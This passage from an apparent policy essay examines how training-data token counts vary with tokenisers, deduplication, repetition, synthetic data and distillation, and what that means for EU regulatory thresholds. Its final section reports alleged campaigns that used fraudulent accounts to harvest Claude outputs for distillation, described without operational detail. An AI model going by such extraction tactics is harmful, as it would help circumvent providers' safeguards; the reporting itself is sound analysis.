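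A summary can also apply to models that don't exist yet. According to OpenAI, the information on data in its GPT-6 Astra summary holds for "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". When a provider trains a model further on data that changes the summary, the Commission requires an update every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. If a later version needs its own summary, that summary only has to cover the added data, as is the case for a model adapted from another company's. A model that started with 9 trillion tokens and gained 3 trillion in each of two later versions would have learned from 15 trillion. No single summary would need to show more than 9 trillion, so a threshold would have to apply to the running total.

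### One model, several counts

Suppose a developer collects 40 trillion bytes of English text, 2 billion images and 2 million hours of video. It trains a model on this material, fine-tunes it on 100 billion tokens of examples, and then carries out the reinforcement learning described above. The table shows low and high token counts. The low figure for text uses SuperBPE's 6.63 bytes per token. The high figure uses the standard 4.45 bytes per token, then increases the resulting count by roughly 60%, the margin by which Claude's count exceeded the others in Serval's test. The rates for images and video are assumptions.

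| Training material | Low count (tokens) | High count (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6.0 trillion | 14.3 trillion |
| Images | None, reported as a number of images | 2.0 trillion, at 1,024 per image |
| Video | 0.02 trillion, as transcripts | 1.8 trillion, at one frame per second and 256 per frame |
| Fine-tuning | None, pre-training only | 0.1 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0005 trillion, tasks only | 2.0 trillion, all attempts |
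| Total | About 6 trillion | About 20 trillion |

The high count is more than three times the low one, although the developer collected the same material in both cases. Part of the gap comes from real differences in design, since a model trained on video frames learns different things from one trained on transcripts. But the count can vary a lot even for a single finished model. If the model used a standard tokeniser for the text and processed the images and video frames at the rates in the last column, its developer could report 9 trillion tokens by counting only pre-training text, or about 15 trillion by counting everything. The first figure is below the EU's highest band for text, and the second is well inside it.

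To rule out such differences, a legal definition would need to:

- name the unit for text, preferably bytes in UTF-8 after cleaning, or else a specific version of a public tokeniser;
- set units for images, sound, video and biological sequences, and specify whether a transcript counts as text, as video or as both;
- list the stages of training that count, with separate figures for reinforcement learning tasks and for the text that the model generates in attempting them;
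- specify whether to include text that the model reads but doesn't have to predict;
- include changing data up to a fixed date, and require a new count once the data has grown by a set amount;
- add together the data behind successive versions, including the data behind any model that the developer built on;
- specify whether AI-generated text counts in full, and whether a passage counts once or every time the model reads it.

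## How do deduplication and repeated passes change the count?

Web text contains many duplicates, and developers often train a model on the same text more than once, so one training run can have three different token counts. The number of unique tokens includes each passage once, even if the training set contains many copies. The number of tokens seen includes every repeat the model processes. The number of effective tokens estimates how much unrepeated text would have taught the model as much. If a model trains once on 10 trillion tokens of unrepeated text, all three counts are 10 trillion. With heavy repetition, the number of tokens seen can be more than 100 times the number of unique tokens.

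### From web crawl to training set

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots dating back to 2007. Developers extract the readable text from each page's code, filter out spam and other unwanted pages, and then deduplicate, which means removing copies.

For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents. Filtering and partial deduplication left 24 trillion, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). A small program then scored the remaining documents for quality and kept the top 10%, leaving a 3.8-trillion-token training set called DCLM. The table compares DCLM with FineWeb (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*), Nvidia's corpus (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024, *Nemotron-CC*) and the web text behind the Allen Institute for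 AI's open models (*Olmo 3*, 2025). These teams used different tokenisers, so the totals are only roughly comparable.

| Corpus | Starting material | After filtering | After deduplication | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 240 trillion tokens | Not given | 24 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion tokens |
| FineWeb | 96 snapshots | 36 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
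| Nemotron-CC | 99 snapshots | Not given | 4.4 trillion tokens | 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion written by AI |
| Olmo 3 (web text only) | 252.6 billion documents | 38.8 billion documents | 9.7 billion documents (8 trillion tokens) | 4.5 trillion tokens |

Nvidia has since added over 2.5 trillion tokens to its corpus, most of them rephrased web text, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

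The total also depends on which program extracts the text and whether the text is filtered. Su and colleagues processed the same 13 snapshots in three ways and counted the tokens after deduplication. One extraction program with the usual filters gave 994 billion tokens. A second program gave 1.38 trillion with the same filters and 1.8 trillion without them.

### How developers find duplicates

The simplest method, exact deduplication, computes a short fingerprint of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. It removed 67% of the filtered web documents for Olmo 3. But a single changed date gives a page a new fingerprint, so developers also use fuzzy deduplication, which looks for documents that are merely similar. This removed 23% of the remaining documents.

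The usual method for finding near-duplicates is MinHash. Penedo and colleagues listed every run of five consecutive words in a document. They then applied 112 scrambling functions, each of which turns every run into a number, and kept only the smallest number from each function. For any one function, the probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, meaning the share of all their distinct five-word runs that appear in both. The 112 numbers therefore summarize the document, and a computer can compare billions of documents using these summaries instead of the full texts.

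Penedo and colleagues split the numbers into 14 groups of 8 and treated two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This chance is about 77% for two pages that are 75% similar and 5% for two that are 50% similar. Splitting the same 112 numbers into 28 groups of 4 would have raised the chance for the less similar pair to 84%. The program would then have deleted many more pages, lowering the token count without any change in the material collected.

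The number of copies removed also depends on how the corpus is divided. Large corpora are hard to search all at once, so developers often split them into parts, called shards, and look for copies only within each shard. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) analyses a version of this method that deletes every copy of any passage that occurs more than once in a shard. If a corpus contains C copies of a passage, spread randomly over N shards, the expected share that survives is (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). Of ten copies, about four would survive with 10 shards and about nine with 100.

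The count also depends on whether "duplicate" means a repeated document, line or sentence. After removing near-identical documents from a web corpus, Wang and colleagues found that lines occurring only once made up 54% of the remaining text, and sentences occurring only once made up 43%. The repeated text included menus, copyright notices and advertisements, but also quotations and ordinary paragraphs that several sites had reposted.

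Published training sets can contain far fewer unique tokens than their size suggests. Su and colleagues estimated that fuzzy deduplication across the whole corpus would shrink DCLM from 3.8 trillion tokens to 1 trillion, and FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, from 1.3 trillion to 0.2 trillion. A developer could truthfully report a single pass over either set even though the model had been trained on some pages many times.

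### Why removing more copies can make a model worse

Penedo and colleagues trained a clearly better model when they deduplicated each of FineWeb's 96 snapshots separately than when they removed duplicates across all of them. Deduplicating separately left 20 trillion of the original 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates across all snapshots, which they had expected to work best, left 4 trillion, and a model trained on a sample of those was barely better than one trained without any deduplication.

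To find out why, Penedo and colleagues looked at a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication across all snapshots had kept only about a tenth of its text, some 31 billion tokens. They trained one model on this text and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept pages had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. People may also have thought a page that appears in many snapshots was worth keeping online. The Olmo 3 team likewise treats a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality.

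However, these experiments may understate the harm from keeping duplicates. Each model trained on 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 20-trillion-token version, so a page with 50 copies would have come up about once. In a run over all 20 trillion tokens, it would have come up 50 times. Su and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In runs of 1 trillion tokens, models trained on DCLM and Nemotron-CC scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (53.4 and 53.0), even though Nemotron-CC has four times as many unique tokens from the web. The extra text is more likely to matter in a run of 15 trillion tokens, where training on DCLM would repeat the same pages many times.

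### What is a repeated token worth?

Many developers now remove as many copies as they can and then repeat the best pages on purpose. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, calls this control over repetition the most important benefit of deduplication. Olmo 3's developers allowed up to seven copies of the highest-quality web pages. They also expanded the mathematical web pages from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion, and the code from 137 billion to 409 billion. The Olmo 3 report describes a pass through the resulting mix of 5.93 trillion tokens as one epoch, the usual term for a full pass over the training set. A model trained for one epoch may therefore have processed some text several times.

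Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how well repeated data substitutes for new data. They trained over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens, counting repeats. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens. Its error on new text was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

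Their formula for effective tokens assumes that each further pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

D′ is the number of effective tokens, U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at 15.4 from 182 of their runs, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the last. The formula explained about 78% of the variation between those runs. Under the formula, even endless repetition can't make a data set worth more than about 16 times its unique tokens.

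Suppose a developer trains a model for four passes over 10 trillion unique tokens. The three repeat passes (R = 3) add 10 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)), or about 27 trillion effective tokens. The model processes 40 trillion tokens in total and learns about as much as it would from 37 trillion unique ones.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a much more extreme case among their examples of how to estimate compute. An unnamed model, labelled Model G, has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. By the formula, these were worth only about 1 trillion fresh tokens, because so many repeats bring the data set almost to its ceiling. The Commission puts the model's compute at 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the level at which it treats a model as general-purpose.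 A single pass would have taken less than a hundredth of that compute.

Model G is probably Meena, a Google chatbot trained on social media conversations. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, give the same parameter count, data set size and number of passes for Meena. They combined each message with up to seven earlier ones to make a training example, so a message could appear in several examples. Even the 61 billion tokens may therefore include repeats.

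The estimate for Model G extrapolates well beyond the data behind the formula, because Model G saw 11 times as many tokens as the longest run in the study. The fit included runs of up to 500 passes, but no run exceeded 900 billion tokens in total, so a run of 164 passes could have had at most about 5.5 billion unique tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also left out runs in which repetition had clearly made the model worse, since their formula assumes that this never happens. But Meena could overfit, improving on its training text while getting worse on new text, and its developers changed the training to limit this. The 40 trillion tokens in the first example are even further outside the tested range, but that example involves only four passes, and the experiments found very little loss from that much repetition.

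### Can developers get more out of repetition?

Researchers have more reason to study repetition as compute becomes easier to obtain than new text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Good code, mathematical and medical text, and text in languages other than English are especially scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the extreme case of a developer with a fixed data set and unlimited compute. The developer can make more passes over the data, enlarge the model or strengthen regularisation, which means techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training text.

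The newest measurements suggest that no single value of R\* fits every model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models, mostly with 23 million to 361 million parameters, and compared repeated text with fresh text directly. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh data. Repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones at four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes for those trained on 300. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

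Chai and Xiong also found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended up worse than that single pass. A formula for effective tokens can't represent this, because it never assigns a repeat a negative value. Repeating one part of the data several times before moving on to the next also gave much worse results than spreading the repeats out, although the token counts were identical.

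Better training methods can lower the error attainable from a fixed data set. Chai and Xiong cite several studies from 2026 that show this, including *Pre-training under infinite compute* by Kim and colleagues. The methods include regularisation, altering the training text, and combining the predictions of several models.

Changing the type of model can also increase the value of repeated text. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, whereas ordinary ones predict only the next token. Each pass can hide different words, giving the model a new prediction task from the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies Muennighoff and colleagues' framework to both types and finds that diffusion models do better when data is scarce. R\* for ordinary models would therefore underestimate what a diffusion model learns from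 repeated text.

### Which tokens should a rule count?

The table compares four training runs, using Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for the last column.

| Training run | Unique tokens | Tokens seen | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens, read once | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 5 trillion tokens, read four times | 5 trillion | 20 trillion | About 19 trillion |
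| 10 trillion tokens, read four times | 10 trillion | 40 trillion | About 37 trillion |
| Model G | 0.06 trillion | 10 trillion | About 1 trillion |

A threshold of 8 trillion unique tokens would cover the first run and miss the second, which probably learned nearly twice as much. Such a rule would encourage developers to collect less text and train on it several times, with little loss of capability for the first few repeats. It would also encourage strict deduplication, even where this removes good pages. To make counts comparable between developers, the law would have to name a deduplication program and its settings. Otherwise, FineWeb could count as 4 trillion or 20 trillion tokens before its final filters. Inspectors would also need the data itself to check the count.

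A threshold of 8 trillion tokens seen would cover all four runs. It would treat Model G like a model trained on 10 trillion fresh tokens, even though Model G probably learned far less. It would reward developers for choosing better text and making fewer passes, and it would miss a model that learned an unusual amount from each token. But developers couldn't get under it by repeating a smaller data set, and the count doesn't depend on the definition of a duplicate. Officials could also check the count against the model's compute and parameter count.

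Effective tokens would be closer to what a regulator wants to know, but their number depends on the model's size, its type and the training method, so no fixed formula would be fair to every developer. If a law had to use one count, tokens seen would be the better filter. Its main error with repeated data is to flag some models that learned little, which leads to unnecessary evaluations, whereas a count of unique tokens would let capable models escape evaluation.

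## How does synthetic data inflate the count?

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generates. It lets a developer turn a small collection of text into a much larger one, and most of the new tokens survive deduplication because the wording has changed. The facts may stay the same, but models tend to learn more from several versions of a text than from several copies of it, so a regulator can't assume the extra tokens add nothing.

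### Three ways to make training text

The simplest method is rephrasing, in which a developer asks a model, called the generator, to rewrite an existing document, perhaps in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a generator rewrote web documents as Wikipedia articles. The originals averaged 1,243 tokens and the new versions 708. At those lengths, writing ten versions of each of a million documents would increase the total from 1.2 billion tokens to 8.3 billion, including the originals.

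Rephrasing also takes little compute. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens made by turning FineWeb documents into maths problems, tables, tutorials and lists of frequently asked questions. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters generated it in about 14,700 GPU-hours, or six days on 100 GPUs.

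A second method is to have the generator write textbooks and exercises from a keyword or a short outline. Microsoft pioneered this approach with its Phi models, according to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). For their experiments, Kang and colleagues took keywords from web pages and had a generator write chapters of about 450 tokens, many with exercises.

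Developers can also generate many answers to the same question and keep only the best, which is known as rejection sampling. It works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The model is not trained on the discarded answers, although they may far outnumber the ones kept.

### What is new in the new text?

A rephrased document mostly repeats the original's information in another format. A textbook that a model generates from a keyword contains what that model learned in its own training. With rejection sampling, some of the new information comes from the checker, which separates right answers from wrong ones.

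Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) compares rephrasing text with repeating it. Kimi K2 is a Chinese open model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its developers continued training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways, then measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | Accuracy on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
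| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94% |

If the new versions were about as long as the originals, the model saw a similar number of tokens in each run, but the third run had ten times as many unique tokens as the first. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points, even though all three runs drew on the same source. The team had similar success with other large collections, but rephrased each of those at most twice.

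Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, went much further, giving a model with 400 million parameters only 0.8 billion tokens of web text. When they repeated this text until the model stopped improving, it saw 10.9 billion tokens and scored as well as if it had trained once on 6.6 billion fresh ones. Their method, SynPro, instead uses a generator to rephrase the text and turn it into questions and other exercises. Each time progress stalls, SynPro adjusts the generator to focus on what the model has yet to learn. With SynPro, the model saw 48 billion tokens, which were as effective as 34.1 billion fresh ones. A regulator could therefore count the SynPro run as 0.8 billion, 34.1 billion or 48 billion tokens.

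In a larger run, with 1.1 billion parameters and 2.2 billion tokens of source text, the SynPro model did slightly better on average than one trained on an equal number of fresh tokens, but the results varied by test. It scored higher on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz (45.9% against 40.6%), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a passage (49.2% against 52.6%). Niklaus and colleagues similarly found that training on their tables raised scores on a reading test by nearly 19 points over ordinary web text but lowered them on HellaSwag. Some of the apparent value of synthetic text may therefore come from practice with the format of the tests.

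When a generator rephrases text, its own knowledge seems to contribute little. If that knowledge were the main benefit, larger generators should produce better training text, because they know more. But Niklaus and colleagues got a better model by training on maths problems from a 1-billion-parameter generator than on those from a 27-billion-parameter one. Kang and colleagues saw no benefit from using a 70-billion-parameter generator instead of an 8-billion-parameter one.

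The material that generators add isn't always useful. When Yu and Xiong asked an ordinary generator for questions and answers based on a document, 57% of the answers were wrong or unsupported by the document. Rewarding the generator for staying faithful to the source largely fixed this. Without that reward, the 48 billion tokens in the smaller experiment would have been equivalent to only 13.8 billion fresh ones, instead of 34.1 billion.

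### How much synthetic text can a model use?

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. Training on synthetic textbooks alone gave clearly worse results, and in smaller runs the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

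These experiments probably overstate the benefit of rephrasing, because the web text was unfiltered and a generator that rewrites a messy page also cleans it up. Niklaus and colleagues used filtered web text and still found a benefit. Their scores peaked when 60% to 80% of the tokens were synthetic, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Different measures may explain part of the gap, since Kang and colleagues looked at loss on ordinary text, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, which favour training text in a question-and-answer format.

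Training on synthetic text alone had mixed results. A model trained only on tutorials averaged 12.3 across 12 tests, below the 13.8 for a model trained on the DCLM web corpus. Mixing the tutorials with web text raised the average to 14.3. Training on maths problems worked almost as well alone (15.2) as in a mixture (15.3).

Niklaus and colleagues also tested SYNTH, an 80-billion-token synthetic data set from the French company Pleias. It scored 10.0, while the best version of FinePhrase, mixed with web text, scored 17.2. The models trained on the two data sets were the same size and were each trained on about 21 billion tokens. They would therefore have the same token count, and the same estimated training compute if the estimate left out the compute used to generate the text.

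Variety in synthetic data may matter more than correctness. Niklaus and colleagues compared maths problems generated by two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 texts from each, every Qwen 3 text had a complete solution, compared with 68% of those from SmolLM2. Yet the model trained on SmolLM2's texts performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 texts began with the same word, "Problem:". Deduplication would keep most of these texts if the rest of the wording differed, so even a count of unique tokens wouldn't reflect how repetitive they were.

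### When does synthetic data make models worse?

Researchers worry that if models are trained on the output of earlier models, their own output will gradually become less like human text, a process called model collapse. A model produces common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so the next model is trained on fewer rare examples and produces fewer still. After enough generations, unusual words, facts and styles may disappear.

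*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument for a simple case, in which each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one and never sees the original data again. The expected distance between the latest distribution and the original, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is at least

1 − e^(−T²d / 128πn)

T is the number of generations, d is roughly the number of directions in which the data varies, and n is the smallest number of samples in any generation. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the minimum distance is 0.002 after 10 generations, 0.22 after 100 and 0.63 after 200. Larger samples delay the collapse but don't prevent it. Keeping some real data in every generation changes the outcome, and according to the paper, even 1% makes a qualitative difference.

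Other theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But Kang and colleagues point out that such proofs concern highly simplified models, and that a supporting experiment used a small language model trained on children's stories. In their own experiments, adding rephrased text did no such damage, but synthetic textbooks caused some of the predicted harm, especially in small runs.

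Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of synthetic data, so they can't rule out slower damage over many generations. Developers train on the output of several earlier models, but they also add human text. OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on data generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with web pages, licensed material and work by human experts. The mathematical argument that collapse is inevitable doesn't apply under these conditions.

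The danger may be greater for languages with little written material. *Position* (2026), a paper on model collapse and low-resource communities, argues that generated text can more easily overwhelm a small body of real text, and that automatic filters may remove authentic but unusual language. The token count of a corpus in such a language could grow quickly while the share written by its speakers shrinks.

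### Does the effort of generating data count as training?

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit this to data that is not publicly accessible. The compute for discarded samples also counts, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must include the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. This follows from the Commission's general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

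However, developers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. They also don't have to count failed experiments in generating data, or the training of a larger model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one. The rule on synthetic data applies only to the threshold for systemic risk. For the general-purpose threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

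Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the compute used to generate any synthetic data that other models could reuse. They compare generating such data to creating an ordinary data set. A developer can store synthetic data, sell it or train several models on it, and nobody counts the effort that goes into writing human text. The compute used per sample also varies widely, since one developer may generate 10 answers to get a good one and another may generate 100. A company that buys synthetic data may not know how much compute went into it. UltraFeedback, a well-known data set, contains answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute.

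Erben and colleagues would still count data that depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, roughly 540 times as much as training on it, and the resulting positions were of little use to any other model. SynPro would probably fall under this exception in its later rounds, when the generator responds to gaps in the model's learning, but Kimi K2's rephrased encyclopedia text would not. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendation is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which includes synthetic data generation in the total.

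The Commission's rule better prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by moving compute from training to data generation. But it can give two identical models different totals if one developer used public data and the other generated the same data privately. Erben and colleagues' approach would give both models the same total, but it would ignore what may be a large part of the work behind a model.

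### What would the equivalent rule for tokens be?

Suppose a developer has 4 trillion tokens of human-written text. It uses a private generator with 100 billion parameters to write ten new versions of every document, each as long as the original, for a total of 40 trillion tokens. The developer keeps the best new version of each document, which leaves 4 trillion synthetic tokens, and trains a 100-billion-parameter model for one pass over the original and synthetic text combined.

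Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10¹², or 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all the versions takes another 2 × 10¹¹ × 40 × 10¹², or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting the compute for processing the originals.

| What the rule includes | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text only | 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| All text used in training | 8 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
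| All text used in training, plus the work of generating it | 44 trillion | 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Under the Commission's rule for private data, the last row applies and the model is above the threshold for systemic risk. If the synthetic data were public, or if the EU had followed Erben and colleagues, the second row would apply and the model would be well below the threshold. Counting only the versions that the developer kept would give about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so in this example the model exceeds the threshold only because the discarded versions are counted.

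Counting discarded text makes less sense for tokens than for compute. Producing the 36 trillion discarded tokens took compute, but the model never learned from them directly. Including them would make the token count depend mostly on how selective the developer was. If the developer had generated 20 versions of each document instead of 10, the total would have been 84 trillion tokens, but the model would have trained on the same amount of text.

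Counting only human-written text would be easy to abuse. A developer could have an AI model lightly rewrite all its human-written text, train on the new version and report almost no human text. Inspectors would struggle to disprove the report, since it is hard to tell which parts of a data set an AI model wrote. Web pages that developers collect as human text may also be AI-generated.

The most practical rule would be to count every token the model trains on, whether a person or a model wrote it, and leave out discarded drafts. This is consistent with the argument for counting tokens seen instead of unique tokens. In the example, the count would be 8 trillion tokens, and developers couldn't lower it by relabelling text. The regulator could ask for the amounts of source text and discarded text separately, to see how much the developer had expanded its source material.

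Current EU disclosures don't show how much of the training text is synthetic. For example, OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra includes synthetic text in its size estimate but doesn't give the synthetic share.

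## How much capability can be added with very little data?

Once a developer has pre-trained a model on trillions of tokens, training it on a few billion more can greatly improve its reasoning, and in one experiment a few million were probably enough. Developers mainly do this through distillation and reinforcement learning. In distillation, they train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a fairly small set of tasks many times, and training favours the attempts that succeed. Both methods are a problem for a token threshold because they can make a model much more capable while adding little to its token count.

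### Learning from probabilities or from written answers

At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 92%, "Sydney" 5% and thousands of other tokens tiny shares. If the developer can see these probabilities, it can train the student to match them. For each token, the training program tries to reduce

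−Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the teacher assigns to token v, q(v) is the probability the student assigns to it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. From this one position, the student learns that Canberra is the best answer and that Sydney is the most likely mistake.

A developer that has only the teacher's written answers can show the student only the token the teacher chose, so the sum reduces to −log q(Canberra). If the teacher samples tokens according to its probabilities, the average over many answers approaches the full sum. The student therefore learns the same thing from written answers, but with more noise, so it needs more of them. A token count doesn't reflect this difference, because a billion tokens count the same whether or not each one comes with 100,000 probabilities.

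Usually only someone who runs the teacher can see all its probabilities, and matching them is difficult if the two models have different vocabularies. The method therefore suits a company that wants a smaller version of its own model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that this is a routine and legitimate use of distillation. Outsiders mostly have to train on the teacher's written answers.

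A few billion tokens of a teacher model's answers can pass on so much partly because the student model has already learned language, facts and a good deal of mathematics in pre-training. The student also doesn't have to repeat the teacher's search for methods that work. Ordinary text is a poor source for these methods. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, solutions written by people often leave out the steps where the solver reflects and checks. A reasoning model's output includes these steps, and the developer can discard any attempts with a wrong final answer.

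### From 800,000 examples to 1,000

DeepSeek built a set of 804,745 training examples, most of them produced by R1. About 600,000 were worked solutions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The full set averaged 5,355 tokens per example, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Creating it took about 5,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $10,000. DeepSeek then fine-tuned several open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this set, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for high school students), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

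| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

None of the three students matched the teacher. The smallest beat GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, at competition mathematics but did much worse on science and programming. All three were trained on the same 4.3 billion tokens of examples, so the differences between them come from their size and earlier training.

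Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far less data in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions, had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning on each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it would have stopped. If the examples were about as long as DeepSeek's, the training set was about 5 million tokens.

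AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% is seven more correct answers. But the model also improved from 84.0% to 93.0% on a separate set of 500 mathematics problems, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The choice of examples made a large difference. Training on 1,000 examples picked only for variety left the AIME score unchanged at 26.7%, while 1,000 picked at random from the well-formatted ones raised it to 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem more than the paper's main set of 1,000, but took over 50 times the computing time. The examples did not have to be correct, either. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the main set correct, so the model seems to have learned how to work through problems more than it learned particular answers.

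More examples can still help. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model scored 72.6% after training on 800 times as many examples, though it also had a different teacher model. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could achieve the same score.

### How much did companies copy in 2026?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and of training their own models on the results. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives much larger numbers for the following months. The report counts exchanges but does not give their lengths, so the table converts the counts to tokens at two assumed lengths, 1,000 tokens and the 5,355-token average of DeepSeek's examples.

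| Company | Alleged exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 5,355 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 151 billion | 809 billion |
| Moonshot | 23 million | 23 billion | 123 billion |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 65 billion |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 18 billion |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 0.4 billion | 2 billion |

On the longer assumption, Alibaba's total would be larger than many research corpora, so "very little data" doesn't describe every case. It would still be small compared with a modern pre-training run. The European Commission's guidelines mention two small models, with sizes matching Alibaba's Qwen3 family, that were each trained on 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba's alleged total would be between 0.4% and 2.2% of that number.

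These totals are probably upper limits on what the companies trained on. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least part of the replies. Anthropic also says its own research found large gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It says a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the copied exchanges barely touch on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no figures for either finding, and it has a commercial interest in stopping the copying.

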